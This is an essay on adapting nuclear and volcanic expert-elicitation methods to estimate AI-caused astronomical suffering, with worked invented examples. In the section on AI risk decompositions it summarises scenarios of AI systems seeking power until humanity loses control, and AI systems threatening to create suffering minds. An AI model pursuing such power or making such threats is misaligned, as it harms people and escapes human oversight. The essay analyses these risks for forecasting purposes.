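The question also needs a time period. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, places the suffering in the far future. A cutoff at 2100 would make the answers comparable with existing extinction forecasts but would miss most of what the paper's definition covers. The panel could add later dates, as the NRC did for older reactors, or ask whether the conditions for such suffering will be in place by 2100.

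### Whether "worse than extinction" is a fact

"Worse than extinction" combines a forecast with a value judgment, and a panel can write the two separately. Let *S* be the total years of severe suffering in a future, *H* the total years of happy life, and *w* the number of happy years needed to make up for one year of severe suffering. If extinction leaves an empty world, worth zero, the future is worse than extinction when

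wS > H

Suppose a future contains 10^12 years of severe suffering (*S*) and 10^13 years of happy life (*H*), and let *w* be the number of happy years needed to offset one year of severe suffering. An expert who sets *w* at 5 would rate this future better than extinction, while one who sets it at 50 would rate it worse. The panel should estimate *S* and *H*, and leave the choice of *w* to whoever uses the results.

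"Extinction" also needs defining, as it could mean the end of all life or only of humans. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that the end of all life could be an improvement if wild animals' suffering makes the present world bad on balance. On the same view, human extinction that spared the animals could be bad if humans were the only ones who could have ended that suffering.

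### How definitions move the boundary

In 2017 the Foundational Research Institute described a universe with a quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Whether this is an s-risk depends on the definition:

| Definition of an s-risk | Does this universe count? |
|---|---|
| Vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far | Yes |
| Suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering | It depends how much suffering the forecaster already expected |
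| Astronomical suffering that makes the value of the future negative | No, if equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out |

The institute's page contains both of the first two definitions. The one that refers to expected suffering is a poor basis for a forecast, because its threshold depends on how much suffering the forecaster already expects. A pessimist would require more suffering than an optimist before calling it significant, so the two would be estimating the probabilities of different events.

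The definition about negative value comes from a researcher who has worked on reducing s-risks but still admits, in *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks*, to having no perfectly clear definition.

The choice of definition can change an answer drastically. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, because there may be many more individuals. Yet it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. Quoting either view as its opinion on "s-risks" would mislead readers who had the other definition in mind.

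### An invented example in person-years

Suppose a panel replaces the yes-or-no question with "How many person-years of severe suffering will AI cause before 2100?" The panel measures time as the sufferer experiences it, states the minimum intensity that counts as severe, and includes suffering whether it is caused deliberately or not. It counts only suffering that would not have occurred if AI had stayed at its 2026 level, and it plots animal suffering on a separate curve.

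The panel sets thresholds at 10^8, 10^10 and 10^12 person-years of severe suffering. Ten million people suffering severely for ten years would reach the lowest. The middle threshold is more than a year of such suffering for everyone alive today. Humans alone could hardly reach the highest, since ten billion people suffering severely for all 73 years from 2027 through 2099 would total only 7.3 × 10^11 person-years.

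Two invented experts, Ana and Ben, agree on the probabilities of three futures, only one of which can happen:

- A dictatorship uses AI to torment its subjects, causing 2 × 10^9 person-years of severe suffering (1 percent).
- AI-run oppression spreads across much of the world, causing 3 × 10^10 (0.1 percent).
- Companies run digital workers for 5 × 10^12 years of experienced time, in conditions that would be severe suffering if those workers can suffer (2 percent).

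They disagree about whether the digital workers could suffer. Ana thinks there is a 10 percent chance, so for her the last future contributes 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 percent, to the probability of exceeding each threshold. Ben thinks there is a 50 percent chance, so for him it contributes 1 percent. Adding up the futures that exceed each threshold gives these curves:

| Person-years exceeded | Digital minds not counted (Ana and Ben) | Digital minds counted (Ana) | Digital minds counted (Ben) |
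|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 10^10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 10^12 | 0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

When digital minds count, Ana's and Ben's figures differ because they disagree about the facts, and better evidence about which systems can suffer would narrow the gap. Whether to count digital minds at all is a moral choice, which also changes the figures. That difference would remain even if everyone agreed that the workers suffer, because some people might still give that suffering no weight.

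A yes-or-no question could hide all of this. Asked whether AI will cause "suffering on a massive scale," Ana might answer 1.1 percent and Ben 1.0 percent. They would appear to agree even if Ana was thinking of 10^8 person-years among humans and Ben of 10^12 with digital minds included.

Even 10^12 years of severe suffering may fall short of an s-risk. That is about ten years for each of the roughly 100 billion people ever born. It may exceed all severe human suffering so far, but probably not by a vast margin, and it could be tiny beside the suffering of all past animals. The panel could extend the curve to 10^14 or 10^16, much as the LOCA panel divided large breaks into several size classes to see how frequency fell as breaks got larger.

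### The objection that person-years hide moral choices

A critic could say that this unit only looks neutral. It treats a century of suffering for one person as equal to a year of suffering for each of a hundred people, and it gives torture no more weight than any other suffering above the minimum intensity. It also counts a year of a digital mind's suffering either the same as a human's or not at all.

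A panel can make most of these moral choices easy to change by publishing, alongside its totals, how many beings of each kind suffer, for how long and how intensely. Suppose a reader thinks a digital year matters one hundredth as much as a human year. The digital workers' 5 × 10^12 years become 5 × 10^10, which still exceeds the middle threshold but not the highest. For that reader, Ana's curve becomes 1.3 percent, 0.3 percent and zero, and the panel doesn't need to interview her again.

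Gallons per minute don't measure harm either. The LOCA panel used them because flow determines what the plant's emergency systems must handle, and other analysts could work out the consequences for people. Engineers can measure flow, but nobody can measure suffering directly, least of all in digital minds. The Foundational Research Institute fears that people could make these "voiceless" minds suffer without noticing. Two experts could accept the same written minimum and still apply it differently to an unfamiliar mind, so a panel on AI outcomes would need to test its wording on several described cases before asking for probabilities.

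On some moral views, no number of shorter ordeals adds up to one lifetime of torture. A person who holds such a view can't use a total in person-years and would want a curve for the number of beings who suffer severely throughout their lives. The panel could draw that curve only if it had recorded how long each being's suffering lasts, because the total doesn't include that information.

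## Choosing the panel and dividing its roles

In the 1980s, two groups of experts answered the same well-defined question about earthquake hazards at American nuclear plants and got very different results. The dispute that followed led to the detailed rules hazard analysts now have about who sits on a panel and what each member does.

### Two studies of the same reactor sites

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute published their main results in 1989. The NRC paid for Livermore's study, which covered the 69 sites east of the Rocky Mountains where nuclear plants were operating. The institute covered most of the same sites. Both studies required estimates of where and how often earthquakes start, and of how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from them. Livermore questioned many experts individually about earthquake sources and ground shaking,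 then combined their answers. The institute grouped its earthquake-source experts into teams and questioned each team, while its own analysts estimated ground shaking with a weighted combination of models.

The two mean hazard curves differed significantly at most sites, although the medians were much closer. A single ground-motion expert's input had shifted Livermore's mean. The differences mattered for policy, and analysts spent several years trying to explain them.

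Budnitz and colleagues blame procedure outright in their abstract, but in their introduction they write only that no completely satisfactory explanation emerged and that specialists had a strong feeling that procedure was an important reason. Some sponsors had wanted the committee to resolve the dispute, but it chose to recommend a better method and did not search either study for errors. The diagnosis is therefore the informed opinion of seven specialists, and nobody tested it by putting the same experts through a different procedure.

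The committee found weaknesses that could plausibly have caused trouble. Experts, analysts and other interested parties shared responsibility for the final numbers so loosely that no one was clearly accountable for them. Experts had too little time to question one another face to face, and some complained that the method of combining their answers was a "black box." Most earlier studies had also decided in advance to weight every expert equally, whether or not they had all seen the same evidence.

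A National Research Council panel reviewed the committee's November 1994 draft. Budnitz and colleagues say the panel's comments directed them to key issues that needed more attention.

### Four levels of effort

The committee defined four levels of study, so that the owner of an ordinary building would not have to pay for the same process as the owner of a reactor. The current version comes from the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018):

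| Level | How the evaluators learn about rival models | Evaluators | Peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They read the literature | About 2 | About 2 |
| 2 | They also contact outside experts one by one | A small team | 2 or more |
| 3 | They also bring outside experts together in workshops | At least 5 for each subject | 4 to 7 |
| 4 | They hold the same workshops, but each evaluator builds a separate model and a facilitator combines them | 5 to 10 people, or 4 to 6 small teams, for each subject | 4 to 7 |

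Budnitz and colleagues illustrate the first three levels with a bridge in southeastern Illinois. At Level 1, an analyst reads earlier hazard studies of the area. At Level 2, she also calls a geologist who believes that large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years, and asks how he dated them and how he knows they were large. If federal money for strengthening the bridge depends on the answer, she can move to Level 3 and have him debate his critics in front of her.

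In principle, she could treat that one question at Level 3 and everything else at Level 1. But projects had not mixed levels this way by 2009, according to *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009), a US Geological Survey report on the first decade of experience with the guidelines.

The higher levels are slow and expensive. Budnitz and colleagues expected some sponsors to spend a million dollars or more. Level 4 studies of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, and of four Swiss nuclear plants each took four years. The NRC has as much confidence in Level 3 as in Level 4, and Level 3 has become the usual choice for nuclear plants.

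The process has been used much less for hazards other than earthquakes. In 1996, a panel of ten experts, chosen from 70 candidates, used it to estimate the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain. The NRC thinks it would also suit tsunamis and other natural hazards, but considers experience too limited to write detailed instructions for them. For risk questions more generally, the NRC has ten-step guidance that Xing and Morrow wrote in November 2024 (NUREG-2255).

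### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

A hazard study needs some experts to defend particular theories and others to judge those theories fairly. Scientists usually build their reputations by doing the first job. Budnitz and colleagues thought that confusion between the two had damaged earlier studies, so they gave each expert a defined role.

A resource expert describes a set of data, including its gaps and errors, without arguing for any conclusion. A proponent argues for a particular model and defends it against criticism. An evaluator listens to and questions both, then decides how much credence each model deserves. A person can switch roles if everyone present knows. The NRC has found this useful because some evaluators who spoke as proponents revealed weaknesses in their own models and even proposed dropping them.

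Some excellent scientists make poor evaluators. Hanks and colleagues note that quite a few earth scientists have built their reputations on "I am right, and you are wrong." Such people do well as proponents, but an evaluator must be willing to give up that role, work with peers and commit a lot of time.

The integrator is responsible for turning the evaluators' work into one result. At Levels 1 to 3, the integrator leads the evaluation team. At Level 4, the integrator is a facilitator who interviews the evaluators separately, runs their debates and combines their models. Budnitz and colleagues insist that the integrator should not act as a "super-expert" who decides which scientist is right. But the integrator must explain and defend the final figures, so that an outsider who doubts them knows whom to ask.

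Agreement about the science is not a goal, since experts who feel pressure to agree may hide real uncertainty. In the committee's own trial workshops on ground motion, experts still disagreed about which single model they would use, but when the organizers asked them to divide weight among all the models, their answers were remarkably similar. The experts agreed about the state of the evidence, and asking only for their favorite models would have made their disagreement look much larger than it was.

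The same could be true of s-risks. One researcher may think threats between AI systems are the most likely route and another may think digital labor is, yet both might assign similar probabilities to each route.

### Workshops, reviewers and the written record

A Level 3 or 4 study has at least three workshops. At the first, the participants work out which questions affect the hazard most and what data exist. At the second, proponents of rival models argue their cases and the evaluators challenge them. The evaluators then build preliminary models, present them at the third workshop to see how much each assumption changes the result, and revise them afterward.

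This differs from traditional elicitation, in which an interviewer questions experts who work independently. The NRC explained in its 2012 guidance that experts in the SSHAC process are expected to interact and learn from one another. They can then share evidence and discover misunderstandings, but a forceful person may also win over the others. This risk is one reason the process needs a skilled facilitator and outside reviewers.

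The reviewers form what the NRC calls a participatory peer review panel. They attend the workshops, comment in writing after each one, and send observers to the evaluators' working meetings. In an older arrangement, reviewers saw only the finished report, when fixing a serious omission could mean repeating almost the whole study. Budnitz and colleagues concede that reviewers lose some independence when they follow a project so closely. The NRC tells reviewers to judge whether the evaluators have justified their models, not whether they themselves would have chosen the same ones.

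The project's documentation has to list all the data and models the evaluators considered, explain why they included or excluded each model, and give enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the calculations. At the end, the reviewers write a closure letter stating whether the project followed the process and whether its authors defended and documented their technical judgments, but a regulator can still reject the study.

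None of the AI surveys described earlier left a record like this. The persuasion tournament came closest, since its forecasters wrote down their reasons. But nobody had the job of weighing both sides' arguments and defending a single result.

### What the panel tries to represent

In 1997, Budnitz and colleagues wanted every study to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of views in what they called the informed technical community. The center is roughly the best estimate, the range runs from the lowest to the highest credible value, and the body is the shape of the distribution between them. "Informed" meant having seen the project's data and joined its debates. No such community exists, so the evaluators had to imagine what other experts would think if they had done both.

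Hanks and colleagues report that participants struggled with the idea of the informed community. Some thought the evaluators were supposed to poll their field. In 2012 the NRC therefore replaced it with "technically defensible interpretations." Evaluators still had to study what the wider field thought, but they no longer had to guess what it would think under hypothetical conditions.

The NRC kept the new wording in 2018 and warned against two opposite mistakes. Evaluators sometimes give a small weight to an idea they consider indefensible, just to look thorough, and the NRC wants them to leave such ideas out. They can also make the range too narrow by considering only published models, which may not cover everything that could be true.

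The change of wording would matter a great deal in a study of s-risks. The 1997 version would require someone to decide which community counts. S-risk researchers have thought about the subject, but they chose it themselves. Machine-learning researchers are more numerous, but many have barely considered it. The newer version would require the evaluators to decide which ideas are defensible. Seismologists can compare a model of ground shaking with recordings, but nobody can yet run a comparable test of whether software suffers. An evaluator who rejected the possibility that it does would remove all the probability that Ana and Ben, the invented experts, gave to exceeding 10^12 person-years of severe suffering. A panel should therefore publish the result both with and without any disputed idea that has such a large effect.

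### Evidence that the process works

Budnitz and colleagues set the standard that independent groups following the method should get results that overlap within their stated uncertainty. Hanks and colleagues reported 12 years later that nobody had checked this for a high-level study. To verify that a panel had captured the center, body and range, someone would have to repeat the whole process with different experts. Hanks and colleagues believed the results were robust, but conceded that a project can prove only that it followed a structured and documented process.

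The NRC states that no quantitative test can prove a panel has properly represented the defensible interpretations, and argues that if such a test existed, nobody would need the panel. That seems too strong. No test can confirm that a distribution is correct, but convening a second panel could show that the first panel's answer depended heavily on who its members were.

Most of the people who have assessed the process also helped to create or run it. Kevin Coppersmith, for example, served on the original committee and coauthored both the 2009 report and the 2018 guidelines. Their practical advice is valuable because they have seen what goes wrong, but it is weak evidence that the process gives better answers than a cheaper one.

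Even a careful panel can lack an important fact. After the 1996 volcanic study of Yucca Mountain, magnetic surveys suggested that unknown volcanic centers might lie under nearby sediment. The Department of Energy paid for more data and a second study, in which eight experts made completely new assessments.

The process also depends on very few people. Hanks and colleagues estimate that several dozen American scientists and engineers know ground motion well, but only five or six are acknowledged leaders, and these same people had appeared in one major study after another for 20 years. When the Swiss plants' owners ran their study, they found evaluators in Europe but had to bring in facilitators from the United States. The study of s-risks is smaller and less established than seismology, so an s-risk panel would have a much harder time finding qualified people who don't already work together.

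### Candidates for an s-risk panel

The obvious candidates are the people who already write about s-risks, but they are few and have close ties. Sotala, Gloor and DiGiovanni have all worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering. A panel of such colleagues could easily mistake shared assumptions for independent agreement.

Self-selection probably raises these researchers' estimates too, since someone who concludes that s-risks are negligible has little reason to spend a career on them.

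Hanks and colleagues argue that evaluators don't need to be a balanced sample of opinion, because each sets aside personal views and represents the whole field. This is more believable in seismology than in AI forecasting, because seismic measurements limit how long anyone can defend a mistaken belief. In the persuasion tournament, months of argument about AI changed few minds. The tournament didn't assign anyone to be an evaluator, so it doesn't directly test the argument, but its result is a reason to balance an s-risk panel by starting opinion as well as expertise.

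One solution is to use s-risk researchers mainly as proponents. They could argue for each route, skeptics could argue against it, and evaluators from other fields could judge the arguments. These outside evaluators would need time to learn an unfamiliar literature, and some might dismiss strange scenarios before understanding them. Including one or two s-risk researchers among the evaluators would help, as long as they were willing to criticize their own work.

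Several subjects that matter for s-risks have their own specialists, most of whom don't study AI:

| Subject | What specialists could tell the panel | Limits of their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience research | Which features of a brain or of behavior suggest suffering | It comes from humans and other animals |
| Conflict studies | Why bargaining fails, and how often leaders carry out threats | It concerns human leaders and states |
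| History of atrocity | How regimes organize mass cruelty, and who or what stops them | Past victims could not be copied or run at high speed |
| Economics of farming and forced labor | When it pays to keep workers or animals in misery | Designers might be able to make digital workers that don't suffer |

Sentience research may affect the panel's probabilities most. Ana and Ben disagreed only about whether digital workers could suffer, and that made Ben's probability for the highest threshold five times Ana's. A panel of only AI researchers would have to guess whether digital workers could suffer.

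A historian or a sentience researcher could serve as a resource expert, attending one or two workshops to answer the evaluators' questions without having to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An s-risk study could also divide its work between two teams, as earthquake studies do. One team would estimate the probability of AI-related events, such as a dictatorship with obedient AI or a failed negotiation between AI systems. The other would estimate how many beings would suffer in each case, how severely and for how long. The teams would have to meet often, since they could easily mean different things by "digital worker."

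### Employers and funders

AI companies employ many of the people who know the most about advanced systems. These employees might give low estimates to protect their employer, or high ones because they want it to be more careful. Researchers at organizations that work on s-risks also have an incentive to give high estimates, since donors have less reason to support them if the risk turns out to be tiny. These motives can bias even honest experts, because people tend to look harder for flaws in conclusions that would hurt them.

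Earthquake panels have not eliminated such interests. Hanks and colleagues note that the vast majority of relevant experts work for private consulting companies or federal agencies. The NRC doesn't automatically exclude someone with a conflict of interest, but wants the project to record the conflict. It also advises against letting one organization dominate an evaluation team. Peer reviewers serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. The sponsor can attend workshops as an observer but should not intervene in the technical work.

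An s-risk panel could adopt all of these rules, and two further steps would help. It could publish each member's estimate next to their employer and main sources of funding, so that readers could see whether the figures differ by affiliation. Some company employees might then refuse to take part or change their answers, so the panel may have to publish group averages instead. It could also follow SSHAC's example and seek money from several organizations with different interests. These might be a government agency, an AI company and a charity, although three sponsors would take longer than one to agree on a plan.

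### Documentation that could help someone cause harm

Full documentation carries little danger in seismology, since knowing how fast a fault slips doesn't help anyone cause an earthquake. But some documents about s-risks could be dangerous. A detailed account of how to make a threat of mass suffering credible might help someone make such a threat, and a sadistic ruler could use a description of efficient ways to torment digital minds. Researchers call a risk that comes from spreading true information an information hazard.

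The danger of publishing varies by route. A report on digital labor would mostly describe bad working conditions and why a company might accept them, which could help lawmakers more than anyone else. Publishing how a near miss could happen would mainly help engineers avoid one. Threats and deliberate cruelty need the most care, although some general ideas about them are already public, such as the punishment in the *Black Mirror* episode.

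If a panel left out the dangerous routes, its estimate would omit much of what s-risk researchers worry about. Telling experts to keep every scenario vague would bring back the ambiguity that careful definitions are meant to remove. Keeping the whole study secret would protect the details, but outsiders would have no way to find mistakes.

A better compromise is to publish the questions, the probabilities and the general reasons for them, and to put only the hazardous details in a restricted appendix. The peer reviewers and at least one skeptic from outside the field would read the appendix. The panel would also publish its estimate without the restricted scenarios, so that readers could see how much of the result depends on evidence they can't check. If removing those scenarios lowered the estimate from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, most readers could ignore the appendix, but if it lowered the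 estimate to 0.01 percent, they would be relying almost entirely on the reviewers.

Secrecy also makes it easy to protect a weak argument by calling it dangerous. Someone other than a passage's author should therefore decide whether to restrict it, based on how much it would help an attacker beyond what is already in print. This takes time and requires a reviewer who understands both security and the subject. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the full calculation, so the study would fall short of the NRC's standard for documentation.

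### How large a first study should be

A Level 3 study with two evaluation teams would need at least 14 people: five on each team and four reviewers. It would also need proponents, resource experts and a project manager. In such a small field, many reviewers would know the people whose work they were reviewing.

Speed matters too. Budnitz and colleagues wanted results to stay stable for five to ten years unless significant new information appeared. AI changes so quickly that a four-year study might be out of date before its authors published it. These are reasons to start with something smaller:

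| Design | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 study with one added workshop | The panel could repeat it often as AI changes | Proponents and critics would have less time to challenge one another |
| Level 3 study with two teams | Specialists in AI and in suffering would each get a full evaluation | It could take years and use up most of the qualified people |
| Two separate Level 2 studies with the same question and data | Comparing the results would show how much depends on the choice of panel | It would need twice as many evaluators and nearly twice the money |

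The NRC already allows the first design, in which a workshop increases confidence in a Level 2 study. This design is the cheapest way to find out whether the questions make sense to people outside the field.

The third design would be the most informative if a sponsor could afford it. One team might consist mostly of people who take s-risks seriously, and the other mostly of people who doubt them. If the first team put the probability of exceeding a threshold at 1 percent and the second put it at one in 100,000, readers would know that a single panel's figure could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 for reasons that its stated uncertainty might not include. Similar figures would pass the test that Budnitz and colleagues set in 1997, but they would not prove either team right, because both teams would use the same data and might have the same blind spots.

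## Breaking a rare event into parts that can be estimated

Even a well-chosen panel can't say much if asked directly about an event with a frequency of one in 60 million per year, because nobody has an intuition for numbers that small. Hazard analysts instead split the event into parts that experts know something about, get an estimate for each part, and combine the estimates. The volcanic study of Yucca Mountain is a useful example because its basic calculation has only two factors and geologists later drilled holes to check one of its inputs.

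### Molten rock and a waste repository

The US Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste about 300 meters below the surface of Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Small volcanoes have erupted in the surrounding desert for millions of years. The latest eruption happened about 80,000 years ago at Lathrop Wells, 20 kilometers south of the site, according to the NRC's *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain* (2008), a review by the agency's advisory committee on nuclear waste. Magma rises there through dikes, the cracks it fills on the way up. A dike that cut through the repository could damage the waste containers and carry radioactive material to the surface.

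*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) reports how ten earth scientists estimated the yearly chance, over the next 10,000 years, that magma would enter the repository, whether or not it went on to erupt. The project took about 18 months and included four workshops and two field trips to nearby volcanoes. The specialists who presented rival models included two critics of the Department of Energy's estimates, Chih-Hsiang Ho and Eugene Smith of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas.

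The answer mattered because the department would not have to work out what an eruption could do to the waste if the chance of one fell below a regulatory cutoff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) excludes from the department's safety calculations any event with less than one chance in 100,000,000 per year. An earlier wording put the cutoff at one chance in 10,000 within 10,000 years, which is the same rate on average.

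### A rate multiplied by a probability

In its simplest form, the panel's calculation was

frequency = (N / T) × (a / A)

*N* is the number of volcanic events in a region over the past *T* years, so *N*/*T* is the rate of events. *A* is the area of the region, and *a* is the area of the repository, enlarged to allow for dikes that start outside it and run into it. If an event is equally likely anywhere in the region, *a*/*A* is the probability that it hits the repository.

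The NRC's advisers report that most published estimates of the rate lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year. Most estimates of the probability of a hit lie between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Multiplying these ranges gives between one in a billion and one in ten million per year.

Geologists can map and date old volcanoes, so they have evidence about both factors, but they disagree about how to use it. An expert has to decide whether the past two million years or the past five million are a better guide to the future, where the volcanic region ends, and whether a row of four cones counts as one event or four. Some panelists also rejected the assumption that an eruption is equally likely everywhere in a region, and assigned the highest probability to places near past eruptions.

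### How a logic tree works

Each expert recorded these choices in a logic tree, a branching diagram of alternative models and values. At every fork, the expert divided a weight of 1 among the options according to how likely each was to be right. Coppersmith and Perman explain that experts usually gave weights in tenths, with 0.9 and 0.1 for a strong preference and 0.5 and 0.5 for no preference.

Event trees trace sequences of events that might happen, such as the chains of failures in the Reactor Safety Study. Logic trees look similar, but their branches are claims that might already be true, such as two theories about where volcanoes form, so they represent epistemic uncertainty.

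Coppersmith and Perman illustrate the method with a small tree that has three forks. An imaginary expert gives a weight of 0.8 to a period of 3.2 million years and 0.2 to one of 10 million, and a weight of 0.6 to a region of 10,000 square kilometers and 0.4 to one of 5,000. For each combination of period and region, the expert finds two counts of past events equally credible. The effective area of the repository is 10 square kilometers.

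| Period | Region | Weight of each count | Frequency per year with each count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million years | 10,000 km² | 0.24 | 4.0 × 10^-9 or 3.8 × 10^-9 |
| 3.2 million years | 5,000 km² | 0.16 | 6.9 × 10^-9 or 6.3 × 10^-9 |
| 10 million years | 10,000 km² | 0.06 | 2.0 × 10^-9 or 1.5 × 10^-9 |
| 10 million years | 5,000 km² | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10^-9 or 2.4 × 10^-9 |

The top branch, for example, has 13 events in 3.2 million years, or about four per million years. Multiplying by 10/10,000 gives 4 × 10^-9 per year. The branch's weight is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. Multiplying each of the eight frequencies by its weight and adding the results gives a mean of 4.4 × 10^-9 per year. The weights also turn the eight frequencies into a probability distribution, which shows how uncertain the expert is.

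The order of the forks matters because the number of past events depends on the period and the region. The expert chooses those first, then weighs the counts assuming both choices are correct. The panelists' real trees had thousands of branches.

### The ten experts' answers

The ten experts' mean frequencies ranged from 1.6 × 10^-9 to 3.3 × 10^-8, a factor of about 20. The lowest came from Wendell Duffield of the US Geological Survey, who relied heavily on the most recent eruptions and expected new ones to stay within Crater Flat, the valley west of the mountain. The highest came from George Thompson of Stanford University, whose tree included the possibility that half of all past events were still hidden.

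The project averaged the ten distributions with equal weights, a choice that other studies have disputed. The combined mean was 1.5 × 10^-8, with a 90 percent interval from 5.4 × 10^-10 to 4.9 × 10^-8. *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, a later summary by Coppersmith, Jenni and colleagues, gives a mean of 1.6 × 10^-8 and a full range of 10^-10 to 10^-7.

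Disagreement among the experts accounted for only about a third of the total variance. The rest was uncertainty that each expert reported in their own estimates. The largest part of that uncertainty came from the small number of past eruptions, which would leave the rate uncertain even if the experts agreed on how many there had been.

Coppersmith and Perman describe how the analysts also tested whether a different panel would have changed the result. The analysts calculated the result for every possible smaller panel, including all 252 panels of five, and then simulated 1,000 new panels by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. The mean changed little once a panel had more than five members. They concluded that repeating the whole study would probably not give a significantly different answer. But all these panels were drawn from the same ten people, who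 had attended the same workshops and seen the same maps, so the test could not reveal anything that all ten had missed.

### Just above the cutoff

The mean was 1.5 times the regulatory cutoff, so volcanoes stayed in the safety assessment. The mean rose to 1.7 × 10^-8, or about one in 60 million, when the department changed the repository's layout.

The median was about 9 × 10^-9, just below the cutoff. The section of the rule that sets the cutoff mentions neither the mean nor the median. With the same expert opinions, a regulator who used the median could have dropped volcanoes from the assessment.

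A small omission from the model could also have moved the mean below the threshold. The experts treated each volcanic event as a dike that can extend for kilometers. When the analysts instead treated events as points without length, as many earlier studies had, the mean fell to 5.7 × 10^-9.

### Higher estimates and the record of past eruptions

Some scientists working for the State of Nevada, which opposed the repository, thought the hazard was much greater. Ho and Smith gave a range of 1.4 × 10^-7 to 3 × 10^-6 in 1997. Smith and others later argued that the volcanoes near Yucca Mountain share a source of hot rock with a more active field to the northeast, so a new burst of eruptions could be coming. The NRC's staff used a single figure of 10^-7 in their calculations. The agency's advisory committee criticized this figure as too close to the upper limit of most estimates.

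The two-factor formula let researchers test the highest figures. Nobody has seen a dike hit the repository, but a high frequency of hits would also imply many eruptions nearby. In 2004, Coleman and colleagues calculated that if the true frequency were 10^-6, the region should have had between 40 and 192 eruptions in the past million years. Geologists know of eight in the past 1.8 million. This is strong evidence against 10^-6 as a long-run average, though it doesn't rule out a new burst beginning soon. Coleman and colleagues also checked the past 100,000 years and found one known eruption, when the high rate would have produced at least four.

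### The buried volcanoes

In 1999, an aircraft survey of the region's magnetic field found about 20 anomalies that could be volcanoes buried under sediment, because the basalt that these volcanoes produce is often strongly magnetic. The finding gave the panel's critics new evidence. The 1996 panelists had allowed for some hidden volcanoes, and George Walker of the University of Hawaii had even considered four hidden events for each one observed, but the panelists had not expected so many specific candidates.

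The effect on the hazard depended on where the extra volcanoes were. Perry (2003), in *Volcanic Hazard Assessment at the Proposed Yucca Mountain High-Level Radioactive Waste Repository*, calculated that up to twelve more to the south and west would raise the hazard by 40 percent, which is small compared with the existing uncertainty. No young volcanoes were known to the east. According to *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data*, by Perry, Cogbill and colleagues, if some were buried there, the active zone might run through the mountain and the hazard could be ten times higher.

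The department ordered a more detailed survey by helicopter, which found 33 anomalies. It planned to drill ten of them, chosen partly by how much each could change the hazard estimate. Helping people decide which missing facts are worth paying to find, as it did here, is one of the most useful things a decomposition can do.

Drilling found that most of the buried basalt was more than five million years old, and that none of the younger basalt lay to the east. The youngest buried group was about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 kilometers south of the site. These results eliminated the feared tenfold increase.

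The update was still less certain than the original. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* (2008) gives a 90 percent interval of about 6 × 10^-10 to 10^-7, with an upper end nearly twice that of the 1996 result for the same layout. The mean rose and the median fell, both slightly. The experts had considered a wider range of theories and more complicated shapes of eruption. One expert, whose reasoning appears in the *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, built his model around cycles of volcanic activity. He considered whether the present cycle was continuing, had ended, or a new one might start, and weighted these possibilities differently for the next 10,000 years and the next million.

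The 1996 prediction that a repeat would give a similar answer therefore held up for the mean but less well for the upper limit. The update wasn't an independent repeat, because the project reconvened its earlier panel. Analysts still use the method. Bebbington's *New Frontiers in Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis* describes a study of the Idaho National Laboratory that ran from 2021 to 2024.

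### Decompositions of AI risk

Forecasters have split AI catastrophes into parts too. Toby Ord's 10 percent was a product of two probabilities. The best-known longer version is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps:

| Step | Probability if all earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
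| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022.

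Reviewers of the report assigned their own probabilities to the same six steps, and their totals ranged from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares). Readers can see which steps two reviewers disagree on, which a single "probability of doom" would not show, even though using the same steps did not lead the reviewers to agree.

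More recent work borrows directly from engineering. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors start from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published a method in late 2025 that breaks a scenario such as a cyberattack into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The method first estimates each quantity without AI, then uses AI systems' test scores to estimate how much AI would change it.

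SaferAI's approach is closest to the volcanic study, because criminals already attack computers and analysts can count the attacks. Carlsmith's steps have no comparable record of past events. None of these decompositions gives a probability for an s-risk.

### An invented chain for one s-risk

Consider threats between AI systems, one of the routes to an s-risk described earlier. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic:

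- Before 2100, powerful AI systems with incompatible goals bargain over the same resources: 0.1.
- If so, one of them threatens to create suffering minds: 0.05.
- If it makes the threat, it carries it out and causes more than 10^12 person-years of severe suffering before 2100: 0.02.

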